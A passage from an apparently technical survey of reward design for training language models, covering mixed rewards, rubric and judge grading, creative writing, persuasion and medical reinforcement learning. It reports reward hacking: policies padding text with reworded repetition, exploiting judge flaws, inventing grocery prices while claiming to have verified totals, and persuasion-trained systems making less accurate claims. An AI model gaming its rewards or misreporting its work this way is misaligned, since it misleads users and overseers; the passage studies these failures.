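Each prompt gets only some of these reward terms. A mathematics problem gets the same rule-based reward as in earlier training. A general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and a separate reward model scores the responses in each set. Every prompt also gets the language reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. DeepSeek kept this term because it made the reasoning easier to read, even though it slightly lowered performance.

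The helpfulness reward model scores only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scores the chain of thought as well.

### Together, in sequence or apart

DeepSeek added preference rewards only near the end of that stage, to limit reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover DeepSeek-R1, gives another reason for the order. According to the survey, rule-based rewards first build fragile reasoning skills, and preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are solid. This is an interpretation, not an experimental result. DeepSeek also kept rule-graded problems in the final stage, which probably helped the model retain what it had learned.

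Other developers train on many kinds of task at once. NVIDIA reports that it trained its open model Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, using about 1.2 million rollouts. NVIDIA counts unit tests, simulators, reward models and language-model judges as verifiers, so we can't tell from the total how much of the training relied on programmatic checks.

DeepSeek has since chosen a third approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten expert models separately, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its own domain, and then merging their skills into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response. At each position, an expert supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The quantity to minimise is

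w₁ · KL(student ‖ expert 1) + … + w_N · KL(student ‖ expert N)

where the weights w₁ to w_N reflect the importance of each expert. Cheaper versions of this method estimate the KL divergence from the one token that the student chose, which makes the updates noisy. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

Developers don't train the student on rewards at this stage, so they don't have to decide how to weigh style against correct proofs. According to DeepSeek, distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often results from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging the experts' parameters. Distillation doesn't remove reward hacking, though. If a writing expert has learned to exploit flaws in its judge, the student will learn to write the same way.

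### Adding rewards and cancelling them

When several graders score the same response, the developer has to combine their scores into one number, most simply by adding them. In an example from NVIDIA's guide to reinforcement learning, a coding agent earns 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of a test and 1 for completing the task, and loses 1 for an unsafe action.

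If these points simply add up, an agent that earns all of them but also does something unsafe gets 0.6, the same as an agent that works safely but falls just short of completing the task. The scores match because the penalty for unsafe behavior only cancels the reward for finishing.

A gate, such as one of Rubicon's vetoes, sets the whole reward to zero when a response breaks a hard constraint. The unsafe agent therefore gets 0, while the safe one still gets 0.6.

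Gates have two drawbacks. If every rollout in a group breaks the constraint, they all get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from that group, even if some came much closer than others to satisfying it. A gate also makes grading errors more harmful, because one mistaken report of a violation cancels all the reward the response earned on other criteria. Gates are therefore safest for constraints that a program can check.

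### Why the scale of a reward matters

In a mixed batch, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also determines how much each kind of prompt affects the update. Suppose a batch contains a mathematics problem and a request for a letter to a landlord, with four rollouts for each. Two of the mathematics answers are right, so the right answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. A judge scores the letters 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which become advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

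A developer who trusts the judge less can't reduce the letters' weight by shrinking their scores, because scores of 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05 produce the same advantages as the original scores. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, the squared advantages add up to the number of rollouts, so the four letters count as much as the four mathematics answers.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured how often noise in a judge's scores changes the direction of an update. For each of 100 prompts with constraints that a program could check, they had a model score the same 16 responses ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding the results of the program's checks to the reward cut this to 11.8%. They chose prompts whose responses differed in the constraints they met, so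 the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of prompts.

They also changed the formula for the advantage to

Aᵢ = 6 · (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)

The four letters now get advantages of 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, while the mathematics answers get 3 and −3. In effect, the formula divides the rewards in every group by the same standard deviation, about 0.17, instead of by the group's own. In a small test on open-ended prompts, training with this formula improved faster and reached a higher peak than training with the usual one. The change also alters the overall size of the updates, which may explain some of the difference.

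### Combining a rubric, an overall score and a program

Weng and colleagues used this formula to train models on about 13,000 prompts for instruction-following, writing and decisions with incomplete information. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing a reference answer. A smaller model turned explicit constraints, such as word limits and required phrases, into short programs. Each response then got up to three scores between 0 and 1:

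- The rubric score, s_r, is the weighted average of a judge's verdicts, which are 1 for a criterion the response meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets and 0 otherwise.
- The overall score, s_g, is a single mark out of 10 from the same judge without the rubric, divided by 10.
- The code score, s_c, is the share of the programs that the response passes.

The reward is

(s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

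When a prompt has no constraints that a program can check, the code score is left out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues expected the overall score to be most useful early in training, when responses to the same prompt still differ widely in general quality.

Suppose the letter to the landlord may contain at most 200 words. One rollout is persuasive but too long, so it scores 0.9 on the rubric, 0.9 overall and 0 on the code check. Another is dull but short enough, and scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Over the course of training, the reward for the long letter falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the reward for the short one rises from 0.67 to 0.75, so the word limit matters more as training goes on. It never becomes a gate, because the long letter always gets some reward.

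To test each part of the reward, the researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with different combinations of the parts, keeping everything else fixed. They also trained it with the eight-billion-parameter Skywork preference model. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints, and on WritingBench, where GPT-4.1 judges the writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
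|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The full combination did best on both tests. Adding the overall score to the rubric raised the average over these two benchmarks and a third, IFBench, by only 0.6 points. Adding the programs raised it by another 2.1, mostly through better results on the constraints that the programs test. On writing, the preference model beat the combination of the rubric and the overall score, and it doesn't require anyone to write a rubric. The case for combining rewards is therefore much stronger for prompts with explicit constraints than for writing in general.

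The best grader was again not the best training reward. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a grader prefers the better response, grading by overall score alone reached 80.0 and grading by rubric alone reached 77.0. Training with either reward gave almost the same results on IFEval, but the rubric gave clearly better results on WritingBench.

The full reward also improved three other models. Across all four, the average score on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 65.4, compared with 63.1 for Rubicon's model, which started from the same base but trained on different data. Qwen3-30B-A3B's mathematics and science scores changed by less than a point, even though the training prompts included no problems from those subjects.

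### Splitting one rubric between a program and a judge

Code checks in Weng and colleagues' system cover only surface features of a response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from a team at Huawei, also uses code to check some of the content. It applies a method called RLR³ to questions about images, such as charts, scanned documents and geometry diagrams.

RLR³ sends each rubric criterion to one of two graders. If a criterion has a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time from the response and a program compares it with the answer key. If the criterion needs interpretation, a language model judges it as unmet, partly met or fully met.

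The model that extracts the value doesn't receive the answer key, because it might copy the right answer from there instead of finding it in the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave one. To test these precautions, the researchers graded 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The bad ones included responses with reasoning but no final answer, and adversarial responses designed to fool the grader. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary responses and how often those two kinds of bad response received undeserved credit.

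| Setup | Accuracy, ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the key | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed across these setups, so it would not have helped choose between them. The precautions reduced undeserved credit, but even the best setup gave it in 18% of adversarial cases, so a policy would still have many errors to exploit.

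The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three datasets, once with RLR³ and once with an ordinary RLVR reward for the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. RLVR raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, and RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Some of RLR³'s advantage may come from the extra information in its rubrics, which also reward intermediate facts and reasoning steps, rather than from splitting the criteria between graders. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, so the averages after training are probably a little high.

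RLR³ also uses a gate. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Before applying the gate, RLR³ spreads out each criterion's scores within the group of responses. If three transcriptions of a document score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, all above the pass mark, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Weng and colleagues do the opposite and keep small differences small. Stretching makes sense when a program measures the difference, because a transcription with one error really is better than one with ten. But it can make the gate too strict. If the best response in a group scores 0.98 on two essential criteria, a response that scores 0.95 on both counts as only partly meeting them and gets no reward.

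RLR³ also relies on a trained grader. Before training, the grader matched the median verdict of several frontier models on 71.7% of criteria. SFT raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning on the same kind of labels raised it to 95.0%. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as both policy and grader, scoring its own open-ended answers against rubrics. Training on checkable tasks is meant to keep its judgment accurate. It is uncertain how far that accuracy carries over to grading a eulogy, since DeepSeek-R1's skill at mathematics didn't make it a particularly good grader.

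### AgentOmnia's reward router

*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, applies mixed rewards to agents that use tools for tasks such as planning purchases or choosing suppliers. A router uses each task's labels to select rules, a rubric or both for grading an attempt. Every result becomes a 0 or a 1, so rule-based and rubric-based grades use the same scale.

Converting rubric scores to 0 or 1 removes partial credit, so there are more groups where every attempt gets zero. When that happens, AgentOmnia restarts the policy partway through a known successful attempt. It moves the starting point later until at least one new attempt succeeds, then moves it earlier as the policy improves.

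If a rule-based check fails to run, the router sends the attempt to a judge for grading. This keeps a good attempt from losing its reward because of a software fault, but it could also let a policy avoid a strict check by producing output that crashes it. Weng and colleagues take the safer approach of treating a constraint as failed if its check still doesn't run after several tries.

The Huawei Cloud team argues that a judge's average error is a poor guide to its value in training. A judge that scores every response in a group 0.2 too high has a large average error, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages are still correct. A judge with much smaller errors can reverse the order of two close responses. The team therefore also measures whether a judge preserves the ranking within each group and the sign and size of the advantages, and whether it gives the same scores when it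 grades the same attempt again.

Reading high-scoring attempts revealed failures that the rewards had missed. In one purchasing task, the policy invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. In another, it happened to reach the best plan for choosing suppliers, but claimed the plan was optimal without comparing the alternatives.

AgentOmnia raised its base model's pass rate on the harder part of OmniaBench, the team's own benchmark, from 9.16% to 37.11%. That gain also reflects SFT on 53,000 examples and a large collection of new tasks, so it is only weak evidence that the router helped.

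### The computing cost of judges

Weng and colleagues had 512 responses to grade at every step. With ten criteria per rubric and an overall score, that would take 5,632 judgments. To save time, they had the judge skip its chain of thought on low-weight criteria.

A training step took 313 seconds with rule-based rewards. With a judge from the Qwen3.5 family, it took 563 seconds when training waited for the judge to grade the responses, and 449 seconds when the judge graded finished responses while the policy was still generating others. When grading again overlapped with generation but used a faster judge from the older Qwen3 family, a step took 337 seconds, 7.7% longer than with rule-based rewards.

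That figure excludes the judge's hardware. The main experiments used 16 H800 GPUs for training and another 16 for grading. If the timing tests used the same arrangement, even the faster judge more than doubled the total GPU time per step.

AgentOmnia also describes grading as a main bottleneck. It sends each response to a judge as soon as the response is complete, and begins checking some long attempts before they end. It groups requests that start with the same text so that a judge can reuse the computation for the shared text.

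### What closed laboratories disclose

Companies that keep their models closed reveal much less about their rewards. OpenAI is publicly known to have used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o-series reasoning models, but that doesn't tell us which grader scored which kind of prompt. OpenAI also published HealthBench, which uses rubrics to test models, but that doesn't show that the company trains on rubrics.

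In 2025, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI. The name suggests one grader for many fields, but it could equally refer to a judge with rubrics, a trained generative reward model, or a router that chooses among several graders. These designs fail in different ways, and the reports aren't enough to tell which one OpenAI built or how well it worked.

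## What has this training done for long-form, creative and persuasive writing?

Readers disagree about the quality of prose far more than doctors disagree about whether someone with severe chest pain should call an ambulance. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that people differ over whether a given text counts as "slop", the popular name for lifeless machine prose. A reward model trained on such judgments therefore learns the preferences of the particular people who made them.

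Length adds to the difficulty, because a story that reads well for two pages can still contradict its plot on the tenth. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score stories by the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on a scale that goes up to 108 and can fall well below zero. The stories averaged 35.1 when the prompt asked for 1,000 to 4,000 words and −11.8 when it asked for 8,000 to 12,000. GRPO also gives a whole story one advantage, so the training signal doesn't identify which of several thousand words affected the score.

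Originality is even harder. A rubric can reward a fresh opening, but once the policy produces one that scores well, training makes that opening more common, as happened with the first line that one of Raychev and colleagues' policies kept repeating. A judge that scores stories one at a time can't detect the repetition.

### Separate rewards for length, quality and format

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on writing requests that people had sent to chatbots. Each draft received three scores.

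For the length score, another model predicted a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A draft inside the range scored 1, a draft of 1,350 words scored 0.5, and drafts over the limit lost credit gradually. The quality score came from a preference model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on hand-labelled pairs. The format score checked that the draft had one block of reasoning followed by one answer, and penalized repetition.

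The researchers normalized each score within its group and averaged the three resulting advantages. This prevents a score with a large numerical range from dominating the average. It also gives length and format together twice the weight of quality, as long as the drafts differ on them.

The policy had to plan in a chain of thought before writing. The length of the chain of thought grew and then levelled off, whereas it had collapsed under likelihood rewards for long answers. Arena-Write is a set of 100 requests on which a judge compares the model with six others. The policy had an Elo rating of 668 on it without reasoning and 1,221 with reasoning. Extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, raised the final rating to 1,447, compared with 1,343 for DeepSeek-R1.

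Arena-Write was judged by Qwen2.5-72B, the model the quality reward was built on, so these ratings may partly reflect preferences common to the judge and the reward. On WritingBench, which uses a different grader, reasoning raised the average only from 8.04 to 8.12 out of 10. The final model scored 8.69 there, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B at 8.68. Its lowest score was in literature and art.

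In a smaller comparison, three human annotators read LongWriter-Zero's writing beside that of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They judged more pairs to be ties than GPT-4.1 had, but still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall.

Wu and colleagues also describe how the policy gamed its rewards. It used stock openings such as "Early morning", repeated its own paragraphs with light rewording to reach the required length, and inserted unnecessary learned-sounding words. Stronger checks for repetition reduced these behaviors but didn't eliminate them.

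LongWriter-Zero came last of 15 entrants when Rajendhran and colleagues tested it on short-story prompts. Its stories repeated themselves and ran far past the requested length. It even finished below LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, an older model trained with SFT that had rated almost 1,000 points lower on Arena-Write. This ranking also came from a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, so it doesn't settle which of the two models people would prefer. But it does show that a model's rank on one automatic writing test can be a poor guide to its rank on another.

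### Comparing drafts with one another

*Writing-Zero* (2025) bases its reward on comparisons between drafts instead of scoring each one separately. For each prompt, the training program picks one of the policy's own drafts at random as a reference. A generative reward model compares every other draft with the reference and gives +1 to those it rates above the reference and −1 to the rest.

With eight drafts, this takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. The standard also rises during training, because the reference always comes from the current policy. But if the reference is the best of the eight, the other seven all get −1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them were better.

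*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each draft its own random opponent instead. The reward model first writes criteria for the prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. A draft scores 2 points if it wins and −2 if it loses. It also loses 5 points if the policy planned before writing a short piece, such as a poem, or didn't plan before writing a long one.

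The paper calls the policy's ability to tell these two kinds of task apart emergent. That seems overstated, since the penalty for choosing wrongly is larger than the difference between winning and losing.

Comparing drafts for quality doesn't ensure that they follow explicit instructions. RLMR, another method from 2025, therefore combines a trained writing reward model with checks on hard constraints. Weng and colleagues later combined a rubric with small programs in a similar way.

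### A reward model trained by screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, January 2026) used the *Writing-Zero* comparison with a reward model trained for stories. Professional screenwriters chose the better of two continuations in more than 4,000 pairs. They gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that reached the screenwriters' choice whichever continuation came first, and fine-tuned Qwen models to imitate them. They then trained the models with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several strong models agreed.

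The table shows how often each grader agreed with screenwriters on 500 further pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model, 32B | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Trained generative model, 7B | 64.5% |
| Trained generative model, 32B | 68.3% |

Even the best of these makes a very noisy reward. If it were right 68.3% of the time during training, a draft that was better than the reference would receive an average reward of 0.37 instead of 1. It is probably less accurate on a policy's own drafts, because those tend to be alike, while Li and colleagues designed their test pairs to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot.

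The noisy reward still improved the policy's writing. The policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on about 5,000 examples derived from published novels. Each example supplied the characters, the background and an outline, and the policy wrote the passage. Human annotators then compared its output with that of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred the policy to the same model after SFT alone in 72.4% of comparisons, preferred the SFT model in 17.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the policy won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

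To isolate the effect of the reward model, the researchers trained a second policy in the same way but with the ordinary preference model as its reward. Annotators preferred the main policy 62.7% of the time. In *RRC*, by contrast, a more accurate generative reward model improved the trained policy only marginally. The results may differ because the ordinary preference model in this test was only 54.1% accurate, barely better than guessing.

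This is the best human evidence that such training improves fiction, though it concerns short passages. The target texts were at most 2,000 characters long, and the policy received an outline of what should happen.

### Rewarding a plan for the real next chapter

The reward can also come directly from published novels. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book. They rewarded a plan if it made the author's real next chapter more predictable to a language model. This is a likelihood reward, with the real chapter as the reference answer.

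Suppose a detective has just found a letter in her brother's desk, and in the next chapter she burns it. A plan in which she destroys the evidence makes the chapter's words more probable than one in which she calls the police, so it gets a higher reward without a judge having to decide whether the plan is good.

A separate story generator writes the new chapter from the plan. People mostly preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to those from an untrained or fine-tuned model. Their preferences matter because predicting one author's chapter better doesn't necessarily make a better story.

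### Human stories in the same group

Rajendhran and colleagues use human fiction in a third way, as competition for the policy's own stories. Their training set has 1,388 stories by 431 authors, none longer than 4,000 words. For each story, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt that could have produced it and invented a chain of thought to go with it. Qwen3.5-9B writes five stories for each prompt, and the human author's story is the sixth member of the group.

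Gemini 3 Flash scores all six on a rubric with six merits, such as pacing and character, and ten faults, such as predictability and inconsistent point of view. Faults can subtract up to 151 points, and merits can add up to 100. Shorter stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault, so the researchers corrected for this. They also added a penalty for overwrought language after models trained to score well on the merits wrote purple prose.

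The program calculates the group's mean and standard deviation from the policy's five stories alone. After a short warm-up, the human story's advantage is

0.4 · (its reward − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose the policy's stories score 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, and the human story scores 0.65. The best of the five gets an advantage of 1.41 and the human story gets 2.97. As the policy's stories become more alike, the standard deviation of their scores shrinks and the human story's advantage grows. Without the human story, training could stall once the policy's stories all scored about the same.

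The next table compares versions of the model, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Story Quality uses the training rubric, and EQ-Bench Creative uses different prompts and criteria.

| Training | Story Quality, all lengths | Story Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 59.2 |
| SFT on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with the human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 70.3 |

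Most of the improvement came from the judge's reward. The human stories added little except at lengths absent from the policy's training, and the researchers trained each version only once. SFT on the same stories badly damaged the model's writing, and its output ran far beyond the requested length. Wu and colleagues had also found SFT weaker than reinforcement learning for long texts, but their version didn't cause this kind of damage.

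The whole run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. In one ranking, the finished model, POLARIS-9B, came fourth, behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human authors. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked its own stories below POLARIS-9B's and so wasn't favoring itself. A more serious concern is that Gemini 3 Flash also supplied the training reward, so POLARIS-9B had been trained for 160 steps to score well with the same judge.

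Human readers favored POLARIS-9B less strongly than GPT-5.4 did. Two raters read 60 responses by POLARIS-9B and two other models without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with the model it started from, counting ties as half. Against Qwen3.5-27B it won 51.2%, roughly a tie, although GPT-5.4 had scored it clearly higher on Story Quality (52.1 against 42.8). Each percentage probably rests on about 40 comparisons, and the raters agreed only modestly.

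The raters praised POLARIS-9B's distinctive voice but complained of contradictory details and heavy, jargon-filled prose, so the penalty for overwrought language was evidently not enough.

### Judges that prefer machine prose

Nearly all of these methods train the policy to score well with a language model, which is a problem if language models give higher scores to text that reads like their own. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. But a Qwen judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, a gap at which a human review would almost never be rated the better of the two. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but much less on whether it supported its claims.

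In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found the same preference in scientific papers. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and asked models to write replacements. Judges preferred the AI-written section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) gives further details from a blog post that Meta published in September. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's length, so neither position nor length explains the result. When the judge used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each section, the AI version won every time. The rubrics rewarded broad coverage and penalized experts for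 leaving things out on purpose.

In Meta's remedy, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the resulting rubrics score each expert passage higher than a model's alternative. They train the policy on these rubrics, then repeat the process, comparing the expert passages with the policy's improved writing.

In a preliminary test on papers held out from the revisions, the human passages initially scored 4.2 points lower than the model's. After seven rounds of revision, they scored 2.76 points higher. The method assumes that the expert's version is better, which is reasonable on average but doesn't explain why that version is better. A rubric could end up rewarding any omission, even though only the expert's omissions were deliberate.

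Meta's researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 then graded the results on a scale that sets human writing at 10. The trained model scored 9.6 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics. In story writing, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every frontier model tested. For Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. The researchers acknowledge that the learned rubrics may favor their model.

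The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgments comparing the trained model with the same model before training. In 18 of them, the researchers rated sections written for their own papers, and they preferred the trained model 16 times. Readers of stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. These margins are too large to be luck, but none of the judgments compared the trained model's writing with that of the experts or other current models. The human evidence therefore doesn't support the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that they have solved the slop problem.

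### Persuasion

Persuasive writing has an advantage over fiction because researchers can measure its success by its effect on readers. They can ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after reading an argument, or count how many go on to donate. This is slower and more expensive than running a program, but it measures the effect directly instead of relying on a judge's guess.

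*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which AI systems argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers used the recorded changes in opinion to train a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. During a conversation, the AI system drafted several replies and used the one that the reward model rated most persuasive.

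Training for persuasion increased models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%, more than the researchers gained from tailoring arguments to the individual. The method used the reward only to select among drafts, which applies less optimization pressure than GRPO because the reward doesn't update the policy's parameters. The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict persuasion well enough to increase it, but not what would happen if the policy were trained on that reward for hundreds of steps.

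The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims made in these conversations. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Much of the persuasive effect came from filling replies with factual claims, and a false claim can persuade a reader as well as a true one. The reward model was accurate about persuasion, since people did change their minds, but a change of opinion doesn't show whether the argument behind it was true. A developer who wants honest persuasion therefore has to reward accuracy separately.

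## What has it achieved in medicine and law?

Medical answers are easier to check than fiction because licensing exams have answer keys, guidelines record agreed treatments, and hospital records show which patients survived. Researchers have used exam questions and rubric-graded conversations to train and test medical models. High scores on either are weaker evidence of a model's usefulness than better outcomes for real patients, because advice helps only if it fits the patient's circumstances, including any they didn't mention, and the patient follows it.

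Lawyers also sit exams, and courts publish their decisions. But a court's decision is a poor measure of the quality of legal work, for the same reasons that patient outcomes are of limited use as a reward.

### Exam questions

The simplest approach is to keep the multiple-choice options and reward the policy for choosing the right letter. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and about 10,000 questions from medical board exams. A correct letter scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a badly formatted response −1. On other questions from the same collection, MedQA, the policy did about as well as a model trained by SFT on the answers. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, it did about eight points better. The SFT model had learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of thinking before answering.

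The policy's reasoning stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that it checked its own work. Midway through training, the policy began to give the answer at the start of its chain of thought and justify it afterwards. When they penalized this, it revealed the answer early in other ways.

Lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions. If a question has six options, a group of 16 random guesses will include at least one correct answer 95% of the time. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

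Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, had already removed the answer options from medical exam questions for this reason. They took 192,000 questions and discarded those that were too easy or might have more than one right answer. GPT-4o rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions. In one, a man has become breathless over two months, and the policy has to name the cause of his heart condition. The correct answer is a persistently fast heart rhythm.

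GPT-4o also compared the policy's answers with the reference answers. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, its verdicts were right about 95% of the time, compared with less than 75% for searching for the exact reference text. They used half of the questions for SFT on reasoning that GPT-4o had written, including its mistakes and corrections, and the other half for reinforcement learning with PPO. The table shows average scores on a set of medical and biology tests.

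| Base model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement learning produced nearly half of the smaller model's gain and most of the larger one's. It also helped more when SFT had taught the model to reason at length. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the smaller model's score after SFT on long chains of thought, but only 1.1 after SFT on direct answers.

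The measured total gain depends on how researchers test the base model. On MedQA, Chen and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model scored 58.7% before training and 72.6% afterwards, a gain of about 14 points. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.9% and 72.2% for what appear to be the same two models, a gain of just over one point. The most likely explanation is that the second team's prompts drew better answers from the untrained model.

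### A verifier that looks things up

Zhang and colleagues trained a model, Med-TIV, to check medical reasoning. It reads a question and a proposed solution, searches PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks as often as needed, and judges whether the solution contains an error. As with DeepSeek-GRM, a program rewards verdicts that match a label. In each round, the researchers used 20,000 labelled solutions and kept only those on which the verifier's eight attempts disagreed.

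Med-TIV leaves the model that answers the questions unchanged. That model writes up to 32 solutions per question, Med-TIV discards those it labels wrong, and the most common answer among the rest becomes the final answer. The table shows accuracy on MedQA.

| Model answering | One answer | Vote among all answers | Vote among answers Med-TIV accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
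| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Med-TIV added nine points over a simple vote for the weakest model and less than one for the strongest. The verifier started from Llama-3.1-8B, which answers about 71% of these questions correctly by itself, so part of the nine-point gain may come from a more knowledgeable model correcting a less knowledgeable one. That can't explain the whole gain, because a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B still raised the same model's score to 72.4%.

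Search helped surprisingly little. In a separate comparison, the trained verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B to 69.6% without search and 70.5% with it. Exams mostly test established knowledge, which models have often memorized. Search should help more when a guideline has changed recently, as long as the document collection includes the new version.

### From answer keys to simulated patients

The Chinese company Baichuan has published three generations of medical models, each with a more elaborate reward. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Its reinforcement learning began with a log-probability reward. The formula updates only the reasoning and leaves out the SFT term, unlike the version that made chains of thought collapse on long answers. Later steps used preference pairs, rules for questions with checkable answers, and a preference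 model for the rest.

M1 averaged 72.2 on 22 medical tests, compared with 70.5 for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 75.0 for GPT-4o. These scores are weak evidence about how much the rewards contributed, because they compare finished models and M1's pretraining data included a curated medical collection of more than a trillion tokens.

Baichuan started M2 from Qwen2.5-32B and added medical pretraining and SFT on two million examples, about a fifth of them medical. It then applied three stages of reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025). In the first stage, rules scored tasks with a single correct answer. Diagnosis and treatment planning in complex cases improved clearly, while questions that mainly test knowledge improved less, probably because a reward for the right answer can't supply a fact that the policy never produces.

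The second stage used rubrics for open-ended questions. Medical experts defined the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy. Language models proposed criteria, and the experts chose those that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10. Baichuan expanded these examples and used them to train a smaller model that writes rubrics during training.

The company tested this rubric writer by comparing its criteria with the experts' selections on 100 cases, and reports 92.7% consistency. But two criteria counted as consistent if GPT-4.1 judged that they assessed the same general quality. A criterion about calling an ambulance could therefore match one about the correct dose of aspirin because both concern treatment, even though a response could meet one and fail the other.

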